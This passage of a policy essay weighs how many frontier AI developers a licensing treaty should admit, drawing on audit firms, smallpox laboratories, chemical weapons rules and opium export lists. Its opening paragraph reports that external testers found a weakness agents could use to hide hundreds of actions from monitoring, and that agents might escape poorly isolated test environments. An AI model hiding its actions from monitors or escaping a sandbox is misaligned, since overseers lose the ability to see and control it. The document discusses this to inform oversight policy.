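Developers share outside testers as well. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's pace of progress in the autumn, also examined OpenAI's internal systems with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Irregular, a security company, has run cyber evaluations for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If such a tester isolated its test environment badly, agents from several developers could escape. If a license required a test by one particular company, a regulator that suspended that company would also hold up every licensee waiting for the tester's approval.

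Using several testers would reduce this risk and make it more likely that one notices what another missed. It would also give more people access to unreleased models, which would create more opportunities to steal them.

When one licensee stops, its rivals should sometimes stop too. If OpenAI paused because it had found a flaw in a training method that everyone uses, a competitor that kept training would be a danger, even if that were convenient for customers. A treaty would need a rule for distinguishing such discoveries from faults that affect only one developer. The developer that stopped would also have to explain its reasons in enough detail for others to check their own systems.

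### How much protection extra licensees give

Suppose that at any given time there is a 2% chance that some common cause has disabled every licensee, and that each licensee also has an 8% chance of being out for reasons of its own. Each is then out almost 10% of the time, and about a fifth of that comes from the common cause. If c is the chance of the common cause and i is the chance of an individual failure, the probability that all n licensees are out is

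c + (1 − c)iⁿ

The first term doesn't contain n, so adding licensees can't bring the total below c. The table compares this case with two others in which each licensee is also out about 10% of the time.

| Licensees | No common causes | A fifth from common causes | Half from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

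In the middle column, a second licensee removes almost three quarters of the risk, a third removes about half a percentage point more, and the next two together remove almost nothing. The probabilities are invented. The 2026 interruptions suggest that 10% isn't absurd, but one year is far too little to show what share comes from common causes. With any substantial share, though, most of the benefit still comes from the second licensee.

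Adding licensees reduces the risk more if they aren't all exposed to the same common cause. Suppose the 2% comes entirely from government orders, and that two states make such decisions independently. With one licensee in each state, the chance that both are out is 9.8% × 9.8%, or just under 1%. That is about half the chance of losing all five licensees in a single state. With two licensees in each state, the chance that all four are out falls below 0.1%.

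The two governments might not act independently. A frightening accident could lead both to stop their developers on the same day, and an agreement between them might require it. Splitting licensees between states also doesn't protect against a chip shortage if they all buy from the same supplier. The number of independent licensees therefore depends on the risk. Five developers could be five independent sources if the risk is bad management, but only two if it is a government order, and one if it is an earthquake that stops TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan.

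Anthropic depended on Amazon in several ways. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, and Amazon researchers also wrote the report that led to the Fable 5 order. This is not evidence that Amazon acted improperly, and a cloud company is well placed to notice a problem. But a regulator that counts licensees should also ask how many of them would be in trouble if one supplier failed or turned against them.

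The formula covers only the chance that every licensee is out, but losing one is also disruptive. With five licensees, at least one is out about 35% of the time, compared with 17% for two. Each loss is smaller with five, though. If the licensees are the same size and one stops, the other four need to grow by only a quarter to serve everyone, whereas with two licensees the remaining one has to double its output. So a fourth or fifth licensee can still be useful after the risk of a total loss has stopped falling.

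### From five large audit firms to four

A regulator can also remove a licensee by revoking its license. Auditing is a well-documented example. US law requires public companies to hire an independent auditor, and very few firms can audit a large multinational. There were five such firms in 2001.

In March 2002 the Department of Justice charged the audit firm Arthur Andersen with obstruction of justice. Its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after publishing misleading accounts that Andersen had audited. Many clients left before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm was left.

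Congress had meanwhile ordered its investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study concentration in the industry. *Public Accounting Firms* (GAO, 2003) found that the four remaining large firms audited about 78% of US public companies, which accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. Nearly nine in ten of the former Andersen clients that GAO examined had moved to one of these four firms. GAO found no evidence so far that concentration had harmed competition, but it doubted that smaller firms could easily audit the largest companies, because they lacked the staff, specialist knowledge and international offices.

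Some companies couldn't choose among all four firms in the market. An auditor may not sell certain consulting services to a company it audits, so a company that bought those services from one of the firms couldn't hire it as auditor without giving them up. Some companies also avoided a competitor's auditor. In *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), GAO reported that 82% of the large companies it surveyed thought they had three options or fewer, and about 60% thought there was too little competition. GAO still saw no need for immediate action, partly because none of the proposed remedies had wide support.

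Buyers of frontier AI could have the same difficulty. A company might not want to send its plans to a licensee that competes with it in another business, and a government might not trust a licensee subject to a foreign power. A cap of four could leave many customers with two choices, or one if either of those licensees lost its license.

### What the government did when there were four

Prosecutors soon had reason to consider closing KPMG, one of the four. In August 2005 the firm admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, which the government said had helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in taxes. The Department of Justice filed a criminal charge but agreed to drop it if KPMG kept to a settlement. The firm paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor.

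Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even affect the national economy. His stated reason was broader than a fear of having only three large audit firms, and prosecutors were already supposed to consider harm to innocent people when deciding whether to charge any company. But the number of firms probably mattered too, because it is hard to see how convicting an accounting firm could have affected the whole economy if ten others had been ready to take its clients.

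The Andersen and KPMG cases differed in more than the number of large audit firms. KPMG admitted wrongdoing, while Andersen went to trial. Prosecutors in 2005 had also seen how quickly a criminal charge could destroy an audit firm, which may have made them more cautious regardless of how many firms were left. Still, the government risked reducing the number of firms from five to four, then avoided reducing it from four to three. The remaining firms could reasonably conclude that it would rather fine them heavily than close one of them.

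The Fable 5 suspension supports the same conclusion. The government was willing to withdraw a leading model when users had alternatives, but Rozenshtein thought the government would want to settle quickly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. A developer that expects a quick settlement has less reason to fear permanent closure.

### How many licensees make revocation credible

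One condition for a credible threat is that the other licensees could serve the customers of the one that loses its license. Suppose there are n licensees of equal size and the regulator removes m of them. The rest have to increase their output by m/(n − m). If they can expand by at most a fraction s before customers suffer serious harm, the regulator needs

n ≥ m(1 + 1/s)

| How far the others can expand | Licensees needed to remove one | Licensees needed to remove two |
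|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 |

The last column matters if misconduct spreads through an industry. If one licensee hides test results and gains an advantage, its competitors have a reason to do the same. A regulator that could withstand the loss of only one licensee could not punish them all.

If a regulator revokes one of two licenses, it creates a monopoly and concentrates power, even if the remaining licensee can serve every customer. To keep two after a revocation, it needs at least three to begin with. Four or five seems a safer minimum, since the remaining licensees may be slow to expand and some customers can't use every licensee, although the audit industry had four firms and that apparently wasn't enough.

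These figures assume equal market shares. A licensee with half the market would be equally hard to remove whether it had one competitor or nine, because the others would have to double their output either way. A government may also resist losing its only licensee, even if there are several abroad. Under a treaty, an international regulator might need each leading state to have more than one licensee before it could credibly threaten to remove any licensee.

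Having enough competitors gives a regulator one less excuse for doing nothing, but the regulator still needs political support and evidence that would survive a challenge.

### Smaller penalties, reserves and transfers

A regulator with few licensees could rely on penalties that leave the company in business, such as forbidding new training runs for six months while customers keep using existing models. Developers are especially sensitive to delay. Hyperdimensional notes that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, even a 19-day suspension removes about a sixth of it.

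Suspension is also easier to reverse than revocation, which matters when the evidence is disputed. Anthropic got Fable 5 back within three weeks, while Andersen's victory in the Supreme Court came three years too late to save the firm. But suspension isn't enough for a company whose managers can never be trusted with a frontier model.

States could prepare for that case by issuing reserve licenses. The holder would meet all the conditions but could not train at the frontier until a place became free. However, the reserve might not be ready. Smaller audit firms were licensed in 2002, yet few of Andersen's largest clients went to them. An AI developer that had never trained a frontier model would lack experience as well as computing power, and investors might not pay for data centers that it might never be allowed to use fully.

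The reserve could stay in practice by training models just below the licensing threshold, and governments could pay it to keep its staff and equipment ready. If the regime had entry criteria and no cap on licenses, developers just below the threshold would do much of this at their own expense, because they could apply for a license whenever they thought they qualified.

Other licensees could also take over what the failed licensee leaves behind. Many of Andersen's staff joined competitors and brought their clients with them, so the competitors gained staff along with the extra work. If an AI developer lost its license, other licensees could rent its data centers and hire its engineers. This could make the expansion in the table much easier, although models don't always run well on unfamiliar chips and engineers can't be forced to move.

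The finished models could go to a temporary administrator. American regulators do something similar when a bank fails, often moving its deposits to another bank over a weekend so that customers keep access to their money. The administrator would keep the models running and perhaps sell them later, but would not train new ones. It would need copies of the weights, the software to serve them and engineers who knew how the models worked. A regulator could require every applicant to prepare for this before issuing a license, much as large banks have to write plans for their own failure.

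Whether a transfer is safe depends on why the developer lost its license. If managers had lied to inspectors about their computing power, new management might solve the problem. If the model itself was dangerous, it would be just as dangerous under the administrator, and customers would need another licensee's model. Transfers between competitors would also leave fewer independent developers. If the largest remaining licensee bought the data centers, the regulator would find it even harder to revoke that company's license later.

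## Two smallpox laboratories and one chemical facility per state

A regulator needs several licensees to be able to close one, but it can inspect each more closely when there are few. Two older regimes limit the number of sites. Only two laboratories in the world may keep the smallpox virus, and the Chemical Weapons Convention generally lets each state make the most dangerous chemicals at a single small facility.

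### From 75 laboratories to two

By the mid-1970s smallpox had almost disappeared, but nobody knew how many laboratories had samples of the virus. In 1975 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked governments and the directors of 823 virus laboratories. It also searched medical journals for papers about the virus and wrote to the laboratories that had published them. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), WHO's history of the campaign, puts the number of laboratories with stocks at 75. Laboratories commonly kept the virus to compare it with samples from suspected cases.

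WHO asked laboratories holding smallpox virus to destroy their samples or send them to one of its partner centers in Atlanta and Moscow. By July 1977, 57 had agreed. The following year, ten months after the last natural case, a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caused a small outbreak, which persuaded several European laboratories to give up their stocks. By the end of 1979, seven laboratories still held the virus.

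That December the commission certifying the end of smallpox recommended a cap of four laboratories, each with adequate containment and regular inspections. *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* (Arita and Breman, 1979) reports that WHO was already aiming for four by 1980. It reached four in 1981, and by the end of 1983 only the laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow were left. The number fell well below the cap, so something other than the cap must have been limiting it. The safety requirements were demanding (Atlanta and Moscow each needed more than three years to build and test a new laboratory), and few others had much use for the virus once the disease was gone.

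South Africa was one of the last countries to give up its stock. It was politically isolated and feared that without the virus it would be unable to diagnose an unexpected case. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of the same history, reports that a British virologist supplied fragments of the virus's DNA, which could not reproduce but were good enough for diagnosis, and that the government then destroyed its samples. The commission also wanted outside scientists with approved experiments to be able to use the remaining laboratories, so researchers did not need their own stock.

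Frontier developers would be much harder to persuade. They would be giving up a business worth billions, and no harmless fragment of a frontier model would replace it. The closest equivalent is access to a licensee's models, which the Intelsat plan would offer to countries that stopped training their own. Access might satisfy a government that wanted to use advanced AI, but probably not a company that wanted to sell it.

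In 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying the last two smallpox stocks as well. Both still exist forty years later. States that restrict a dangerous activity to two sites may therefore find it difficult to reduce the number further.

### How WHO inspects the two laboratories

According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the World Health Assembly has required WHO since 2007 to inspect both sites every two years and publish its reports with sensitive details removed. The Russian stock is now at VECTOR, a research center near Novosibirsk.

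According to WHO (2018), a team of international experts spent five days inspecting the Atlanta site in 2017. They examined the containment laboratory, storage area, inventory, training records and isolation hospital. Two representatives of the Russian laboratory observed, so that each side could see that WHO treated both alike. The experts graded problems by urgency and asked for a plan to fix them within 30 days.

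With only two sites to cover, the inspectors could examine small details. They followed up on an earlier complaint that an air-hose connector kept trapping workers' gloves, and they noted that trainers had not consistently signed the training records. But the laboratory was closed for maintenance, so they watched archived video of a transfer instead of seeing anyone work with the virus. Only two of the experts could enter the long-term storage area. WHO reports that the most recent inspection in Atlanta, in spring 2026, found nothing that needed immediate correction.

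Even this light schedule has slipped. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no inspections of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four years. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains part of it. Inspecting all 75 of the original laboratories every two years would require 37 or 38 visits a year instead of one.

### The vials in Bethesda

On 1 July 2014, US government employees preparing to move a laboratory found vials labeled "variola", the scientific name for smallpox. The vials were in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, according to Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn't have been*. They dated from the 1950s, and tests confirmed that they contained smallpox (*Smallpox vials from 1950s found in fda lab*).

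Fenner and colleagues had expected something like this. Several laboratories had told WHO in good faith that they had no virus, then found some. Others had discovered forgotten samples in California and Tanzania in 1979. As staff retired, fewer people would remember what was in the freezers.

The Bethesda vials show that a government can overlook a stock for thirty years while cooperating with inspectors and running one of the two official laboratories. WHO could have inspected Atlanta every week without finding the vials, because they were in Bethesda. Nobody there seems to have been hiding them. A state that deliberately kept a secret stock, a possibility Fenner and colleagues also considered, would be harder to catch.

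A finished AI model, like a vial of smallpox, is easy to hide. Its weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and someone could keep a copy in a drawer for years. Training a frontier model is much easier to notice, because it takes thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and usually several months. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of finding unlicensed training than unlicensed copies.

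### One chemical facility per state

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its strictest limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, which countries have developed or used as weapons and which have few or no peaceful uses (UK government, 2016). A state may make them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It may not have more than one tonne at any time or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires production at a "single small-scale facility", with three exceptions (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

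| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | Sites per state | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | 1 tonne for the whole state | 1 | Yes |
| Additional protective facility | Protection | 10 kg | 1 | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg each | No limit | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g each | No limit | No |

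The single facility may also use only reaction vessels that hold 100 liters or less, and its vessels larger than 5 liters may hold no more than 500 liters in total. Its production lines can't be set up to run continuously. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit, so they can roughly estimate how much the facility could make even if its managers lie about its output.

A state must describe a new facility in detail at least 180 days before it opens and agree on inspection procedures. Every year it must declare what the facility made, used and stored, and what it expects to make next. Inspectors verify the quantities through visits and instruments installed on site. The treaty does not set the number of visits, which depends on the chemicals and the risk.

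Because small laboratories are exempt, twelve of them could each make 90 grams a year, more than a kilogram in total, without declaring any of it. The drafters evidently accepted this so that inspectors could focus on larger producers. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, with one frontier license per state, a larger number of monitored developers below that level and no checks on small projects.

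The rule doesn't cap the worldwide number of facilities, which can grow as more states decide to have one. It treats every state equally, unlike the smallpox arrangement. But one AI license per state would force the US to merge or exclude most of its leading developers. Each state that used its right to a license would also make inspections harder.

The chemical list has changed very little. In 2019 member states amended it for the first time since the treaty took effect in 1997, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to the *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty. Stored smallpox samples have not become more dangerous either. An AI treaty that took 22 years to revise its definition of a frontier model would be useless long before the revision.

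### Inspecting twelve licensees instead of three

Suppose inspectors can make twelve visits a year and have a 50% chance of catching a violation on each visit. With three licensees, each receives four visits, so inspectors catch a violation with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. With twelve licensees, each receives one visit, and the probability falls to 50%.

This is a strong argument for having few licensees only if the number of visits is fixed. Four visits to each of twelve licensees, or 48 in all, would restore the 94%. If each lasted five days, as WHO's did in Atlanta, they would take 240 working days, or about a year's work for one team. A frontier developer is much more complicated than a virus laboratory, and inspectors might need to be there permanently. Even so, the cost would be small compared with the billions that developers spend on training. More frequent visits would also catch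 cheating sooner, and pacing agreements depend on detecting it quickly.

The calculation assumes that visits are independent. In practice, one visit may miss a violation for the same reason as the last, as when WHO's inspectors arrive during maintenance every time. If inspectors cannot detect a fifth of violations and each visit catches the others 62.5% of the time, one visit still has a 50% chance of success, but four visits raise it only to 78%. Reducing the number of licensees would therefore help less than it appears to, and a new inspection method might help more.

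### Looking for developers without a license

The number of licensees makes much less difference to the search for unlicensed work. A secret project could be in any country with enough chips, whether there are two licensees or twenty. A short list makes a discovery easier to interpret. When employees found smallpox in Bethesda, nobody had to check whether that laboratory was one of the two allowed to hold it. But inspectors with a longer list could look up the name.

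A low cap may also give more people a reason to cheat. At least thirteen companies were at or near the frontier in late 2026. If a treaty admitted three, the other ten would still have experienced researchers and many chips, and their governments might want them to continue. The next calculation uses invented figures to compare this danger with the benefit of closer inspections. It assumes that each licensee has a 5% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, and that each excluded company has a 3% chance of running a secret project, which the authorities have a 30% chance of finding.

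| Licensees | Visits per year | Undetected violations by licensees in ten years | Undetected secret projects in ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 48 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The cap works better if there is no money for more inspections. If there is, it is better to admit twelve companies and inspect them properly. The result depends heavily on how likely excluded companies are to cheat. If that chance were 0.3% instead of 3%, the total would be about the same under either policy: 0.3 under the cap and 0.4 with twelve well-inspected licensees.

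Developers without a licence might well comply. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if states made frontier research illegal, effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors and most researchers would leave. He calls the figure speculative. It also concerns a ban that applies to everyone, and people might respect a rule less if three of their competitors were exempt.

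Under Scher's plan, inspectors would monitor developers that had to stop frontier work, since they would still have the expertise and equipment to resume it. He includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which could continue serving their existing models. If a capped regime did the same, inspectors would have to visit all thirteen companies. The ten without a license might need less attention, but the cap would still reduce inspection work much less than expected.

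The chemical treaty also lets members look for secret work by demanding a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no state has ever demanded one. The threat may have deterred cheating, or governments may not want to accuse each other without proof and then face a demand in return. AI negotiators would be unwise to rely on a similar power until someone had used it.

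### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes checking developers' declarations from finding undeclared work. It concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The table combines its methods with Scher's and with those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and adds what would make each task more expensive.

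| What to check | Possible methods | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed training runs | Compare records with chip activity; repeat parts of the run | More licensed runs |
| Research at known developers | Resident auditors, code reviews, interviews | More developers, with or without a license |
| Known data centers | Count chips; install cameras, power meters and network monitors | More chips and sites |
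| Chip supply | Watch factories and shipments | More chips and manufacturers |
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, searches | More places to hide and more people with a motive |

Having fewer licensees clearly reduces the work only in the first row, and only if they train fewer models altogether. The middle rows could involve almost as much work under a cap of two as with no cap. Suppose the world has 200 large AI data centers and each licensee trains in three of them. Two licensees would use six and twelve would use 36, but inspectors would have to check all 200 either way, because an unlicensed run could be in any of them.

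### Chips and training runs

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to check that nobody removes them. This requires no new technology, but governments may not want to give inspectors the access they need.

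They would also have to watch fairly small sites. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model. A secret run that needed 100,000 chips could use 5,000 in each of twenty places. Inspectors could counter this with a rule much like the limit on reaction vessels, letting chips exchange data freely within groups of, say, 128 but restricting each group's connection to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but would be very inefficient at training a large model together.

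Where chips have fast connections, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. A data center could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could repeat small parts of those jobs to see whether the results matched. They would then check that the records accounted for all of the chips' time. If the records at a site with 10,000 chips covered only 95% of that time, the missing 5% would be equivalent to 500 chips running continuously. Across 200 such sites, that would be 100,000 chips. Accurate accounting at every large data center therefore matters even if only two companies have licenses.

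Software can also help recognize training from a computer's use of power and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware methods, lists 95% as the best reported accuracy. That figure comes from cooperative data centers, and nobody had systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary jobs, it would raise about 50 false alarms per thousand. The number of alarms depends on how much computing the world does, so excluding companies from frontier training would hardly reduce it.

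Chips that measured their own use would make many of these checks easier. NVIDIA's H100 chips already count their operations, but the company designed the counters for debugging, and someone trying to cheat might alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If work began in late 2026, they would become common sometime between 2032 and 2034.

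Until then, a treaty would depend more on people. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could start relatively soon, while most of the technical methods need more research before they can withstand a state that is trying to cheat. Auditors and interviews cost more as the number of developers grows. Licensing only a few developers might therefore save the most money in the first years, when inspectors lack good instruments, and less once the monitoring built into chips is reliable. This might justify a temporary cap, though inspectors would still need to watch the excluded developers.

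Inspections are also risky because inspectors could steal models or pass secrets to their governments. A single inspectorate with full access to every licensee would know more about frontier AI than any one developer. Baker and colleagues suggest using equipment that reveals only whether a developer followed the rules, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Research that needs only a few chips

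A treaty might restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. Limits on research would be much harder to verify. Scher cites a study of the techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small in the world.

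Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. Inspectors would then have a better chance of noticing the researchers. The number of people who can improve frontier models is also limited, probably to tens of thousands. However, AI systems may soon do much of this work, and they could run experiments without any human employee for inspectors to interview.

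Scher lists 28 methods that might help. Those for known developers include resident auditors, modeled on the inspectors the US has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Those for secret projects include rewards for informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar program might work particularly well with several licensees, since their employees would know the field and lose business to an unlicensed competitor.

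The smallpox regime has a comparable weakness, because keeping the virus in only two laboratories could not limit knowledge of how to recreate it. Fenner and colleagues recognized in 1988 that scientists might one day reconstruct the virus from cloned fragments of its DNA.

### Open-weight models behind the frontier

WHO could write to the laboratories that had published research on smallpox, but nobody has a complete list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight AI model. A cap on frontier developers would do nothing about the copies those people already have.

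The cap's effect on later models would depend on how the treaty defined the frontier. If the threshold rose with the best models, developers just behind the leaders could keep training and publishing without a license. If the best open-weight model stayed six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capabilities, as it was in October 2026, the cap would restrict a dangerous new capability to licensees for about half a year before it reached the public. That could be enough time to repair much vulnerable software.

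A fixed threshold would be stricter. Today's open-weight developers would soon need licenses, and those excluded by the cap would have to stop making larger models. They could still find more efficient algorithms or train a model on a stronger model's answers. This second method, called distillation, takes relatively little computing power, and Ansari lists it among the ways around limits on computing.

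A slowdown at the frontier would make the problem worse under a rising threshold. Suppose licensees agreed to advance at half their usual speed while open-weight developers seven months behind continued at full speed. The gap would close in 14 months, or more slowly if the followers had been relying on the leaders' discoveries, as they probably do to some extent. The followers would then need licenses, but their latest models would already be public and about as capable as the licensees' models.

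Open-weight models could also help secret projects. Scher worries about models that can do AI research, because anyone with a copy could use them, perhaps on ordinary computers, to develop better algorithms. He therefore proposes preventing the spread of such models as well as monitoring laboratories.

States could require a second kind of license for publishing the weights of any model above a lower threshold. It would cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai even if they never reached the frontier. Inspectors would have to test these developers' models before release and watch for unauthorized copies, so they might need to supervise a dozen or more companies even under a treaty with three frontier licensees.

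## Closed lists of states: opium producers and uranium enrichers

In 1953 governments agreed on a closed list of states that could export opium, and in 1968 they agreed on one of states that could have nuclear weapons. The United States proposed a closed list for uranium enrichment in 2004. Governments had considered a similar plan for drug factories in 1931.

### Quotas for drug factories

In the late 1920s, factories in a few countries made far more morphine, heroin and cocaine than were needed for medical use, and much of the surplus reached smugglers. The League of Nations called a conference in Geneva in 1931 to limit manufacture. Under the draft plan, each manufacturing country would have received a fixed quota of the world's estimated medical needs.

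The conference rejected the quotas. Manufacturers had failed to agree on their shares at a meeting in London the year before. Countries that bought drugs expected a closed group of sellers to raise prices, and newer manufacturers such as Turkey objected to shares based on past sales.

The convention that came out of the conference let any country manufacture drugs, but only enough to fill orders from abroad and meet its own medical needs, which each government estimated for the coming year. An AI treaty could similarly limit the total number of frontier training runs, or the computing power they use, and let any qualified developer apply for a share. But a government can count the patients who need morphine, whereas nobody has a comparable way to work out how many frontier models the world needs.

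### Seven countries that could export opium

The 1931 convention did little about the farmers who grew opium poppies. After the Second World War, a UN commission considered an international opium monopoly. According to Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, that plan failed, and governments turned to a French alternative, which became the 1953 Opium Protocol.

Article 6 of the protocol (United Nations, 1963) allowed parties to trade opium only if it came from Bulgaria, Greece, India, Iran, Turkey, the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, and only while that country was itself a party. The list came from a proposal to admit only the countries that had exported opium in 1950. The conference explained in a resolution that limiting production required limiting the number of countries that produced for export.

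That reasoning was weak because the protocol capped the number of exporters at seven but not the number of producers. Every other country could still grow opium for its own use, as UNODC (1953), the UN drug office, pointed out. One delegate warned against misleading the public into believing that the protocol limited production, according to the United Nations record of the conference.

Other articles probably mattered more. Farmers needed a license for a specified area and had to sell their whole crop to a state agency. An exporting country could stock no more than about two and a half years' worth of the opium it used for export and drug manufacture. If too much opium piled up in a country, an international board could forbid all parties to trade opium with that country.

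The delegates seem to have been uneasy about the list. They asked governments to stop the seven exporters from fixing prices or dividing up markets, a cartel problem that a cap on AI licensees would also create. They also declared that the protocol's trade restrictions should not be a precedent for trade in general.

A country that gave up its place on the list could never get it back, so the number of listed countries could easily fall. Raising it was harder. Any party could ask for a revision, but the protocol left the next steps to the UN's Economic and Social Council and set no deadline.

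### Thirteen years from the list to the law

Press' *Production of Opium* (1953), a New Zealand newspaper report, called the protocol an interim agreement that a broader treaty would replace. The protocol took effect almost ten years later, in March 1963. At least 25 states had to ratify it first, including three of the seven exporters and three of nine countries that manufactured drugs. India ratified it in 1954 and Iran in 1959, but the third exporter, Greece, did so only in February 1963.

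Iran's parliament had banned poppy growing in 1955, and Iran declared when it ratified the protocol that the ban would stand. So when the protocol took effect, at most two of the seven listed countries, India and Greece, were parties that could lawfully grow opium for export. The list described the trade as it was in 1950. With the same delay, a list of AI developers based on test scores from October 2026 would take effect in late 2039.

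The ratification rule also gave the exporters power over whether the protocol survived, since it would lapse if departures left fewer than three of the seven as parties. With exactly three, any one of them could have ended it by leaving after the first five years, unless another exporter had joined in the meantime. A treaty that required particular AI powers to be members would let each of them end it in the same way. Such a requirement may be unavoidable, since a licensing regime without the United States or China would leave out most frontier developers.

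### Why governments dropped the list in 1961

While the protocol waited for ratifications, governments were drafting a single convention to replace the older drug treaties. Their third draft, from 1958, kept a closed list of opium exporters. Boister counts seven states, but the draft in the United Nations (1964) conference records lists eight because the drafters had added Afghanistan, which prohibited opium at the time but had told them it might reconsider. The draft also reserved exports of coca leaves for Bolivia, Indonesia and Peru.

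Britain, Hungary and the Soviet Union objected in principle to closed lists of exporters, even though the Soviet Union was on the opium list. Boister explains that the Soviet bloc regarded closed lists and strong international supervisors as intrusions on sovereignty. Britain and other drug-manufacturing countries worried that strict controls on farming would reduce support for the new treaty. They also bought raw materials from the producers, so they had little reason to want fewer sellers.

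Delegates from 73 states met in New York in early 1961. Opponents of the list argued that it violated the equality of sovereign states. The United States, France and a few others defended the stricter rules of 1953, but the delegates dropped most of these rules during the negotiations.

A list seems to have been particularly hard to defend on grounds of equality because excluded states could do nothing to qualify. The rule of one chemical facility per state avoids this complaint, as do criteria that any state can meet.

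### Notification, approval and estimates

The 1961 Single Convention replaced the list with different rules for old and new exporters. The table summarizes Article 24 of the convention (United Nations, 1964).

| Exporter | What it had to do | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Exported its own opium in the ten years before 1961 | Nothing new | Nobody |
| New, up to 5 tons a year | Notify the international board of its controls and its buyers | The board could recommend against it, but other parties could still buy |
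| New, more than 5 tons a year | Notify the Economic and Social Council of the same things and the expected quantity | The Council; other parties could not buy without its approval |

As in 1953, old exporters kept their place because they had exported before, but other countries could now enter the market. A new exporter needed what was in effect a license to sell large amounts. Before starting or expanding production, a country also had to consider how much opium the world needed, and had to refrain if it thought its opium would feed the illegal trade. Each government judged this for itself.

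The convention kept the system of estimates from 1931. A country that uses 10 tons of a drug, exports 5 and adds 1 to its stocks, all within its estimates, may manufacture and import a combined 16 tons. If it makes 18 and still has the extra 2 at the end of the year, the board takes 2 tons off the next year's limit. The rule applied to manufactured drugs, not to the opium harvest. Boister reports that negotiators dropped a proposal to make countries estimate their poppy fields and harvests because they found it unworkable.

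Governments also weakened enforcement. The board could now only recommend an embargo, while under the 1953 protocol it could have ordered one. Comparing the two treaties therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a closed list with open criteria. Still, states accepted criteria when they would not accept a list. The convention took effect in December 1964, less than four years after the conference.

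### How many producers there were afterwards

Drug Policy Facts' *Legal Opium Producers* quotes a British campaign group's count of eighteen countries in 2001. This isn't comparable with the earlier figure of seven, because the two measure different things. The later count probably includes countries that grow poppies only for their own factories, and it includes Australia and Britain, which don't collect opium. They harvest poppy straw, the dried plant, and factories extract morphine directly from it.

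Opening the list of permitted opium exporters did not bring in many new ones. India made about two thirds of the world's legal opium in 1971, and it is now the only significant legal exporter. Collecting opium takes a lot of labor, because workers have to cut each seed pod by hand, and factories could increasingly buy poppy straw instead.

Even if the closed list had survived, poppy straw would have made it much less important. The 1958 draft would have allowed only the eight countries that could export opium to export straw. Ten governments, including Canada, France and West Germany, recorded objections or reservations to the draft's rules on straw. At the 1961 conference, the Dutch delegate said his country could not join without reservations if it had to control poppies grown only for their seeds. The committee then removed straw from the articles on state agencies, exporters and stocks,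 according to United Nations records.

The committee also had to decide how to treat straw concentrate, which the French delegate said was 50 to 55% morphine. A UN official explained that if delegates treated it like opium, they would have to limit the number of countries that exported it. The delegates chose to control it as an ordinary drug.

Australia, France, Spain and Turkey later became major producers of poppy straw. Turkey, which had been one of the seven opium exporters, switched to straw in the 1970s. A list of those seven would still have been legally correct, but much of the world's morphine would have come from elsewhere.

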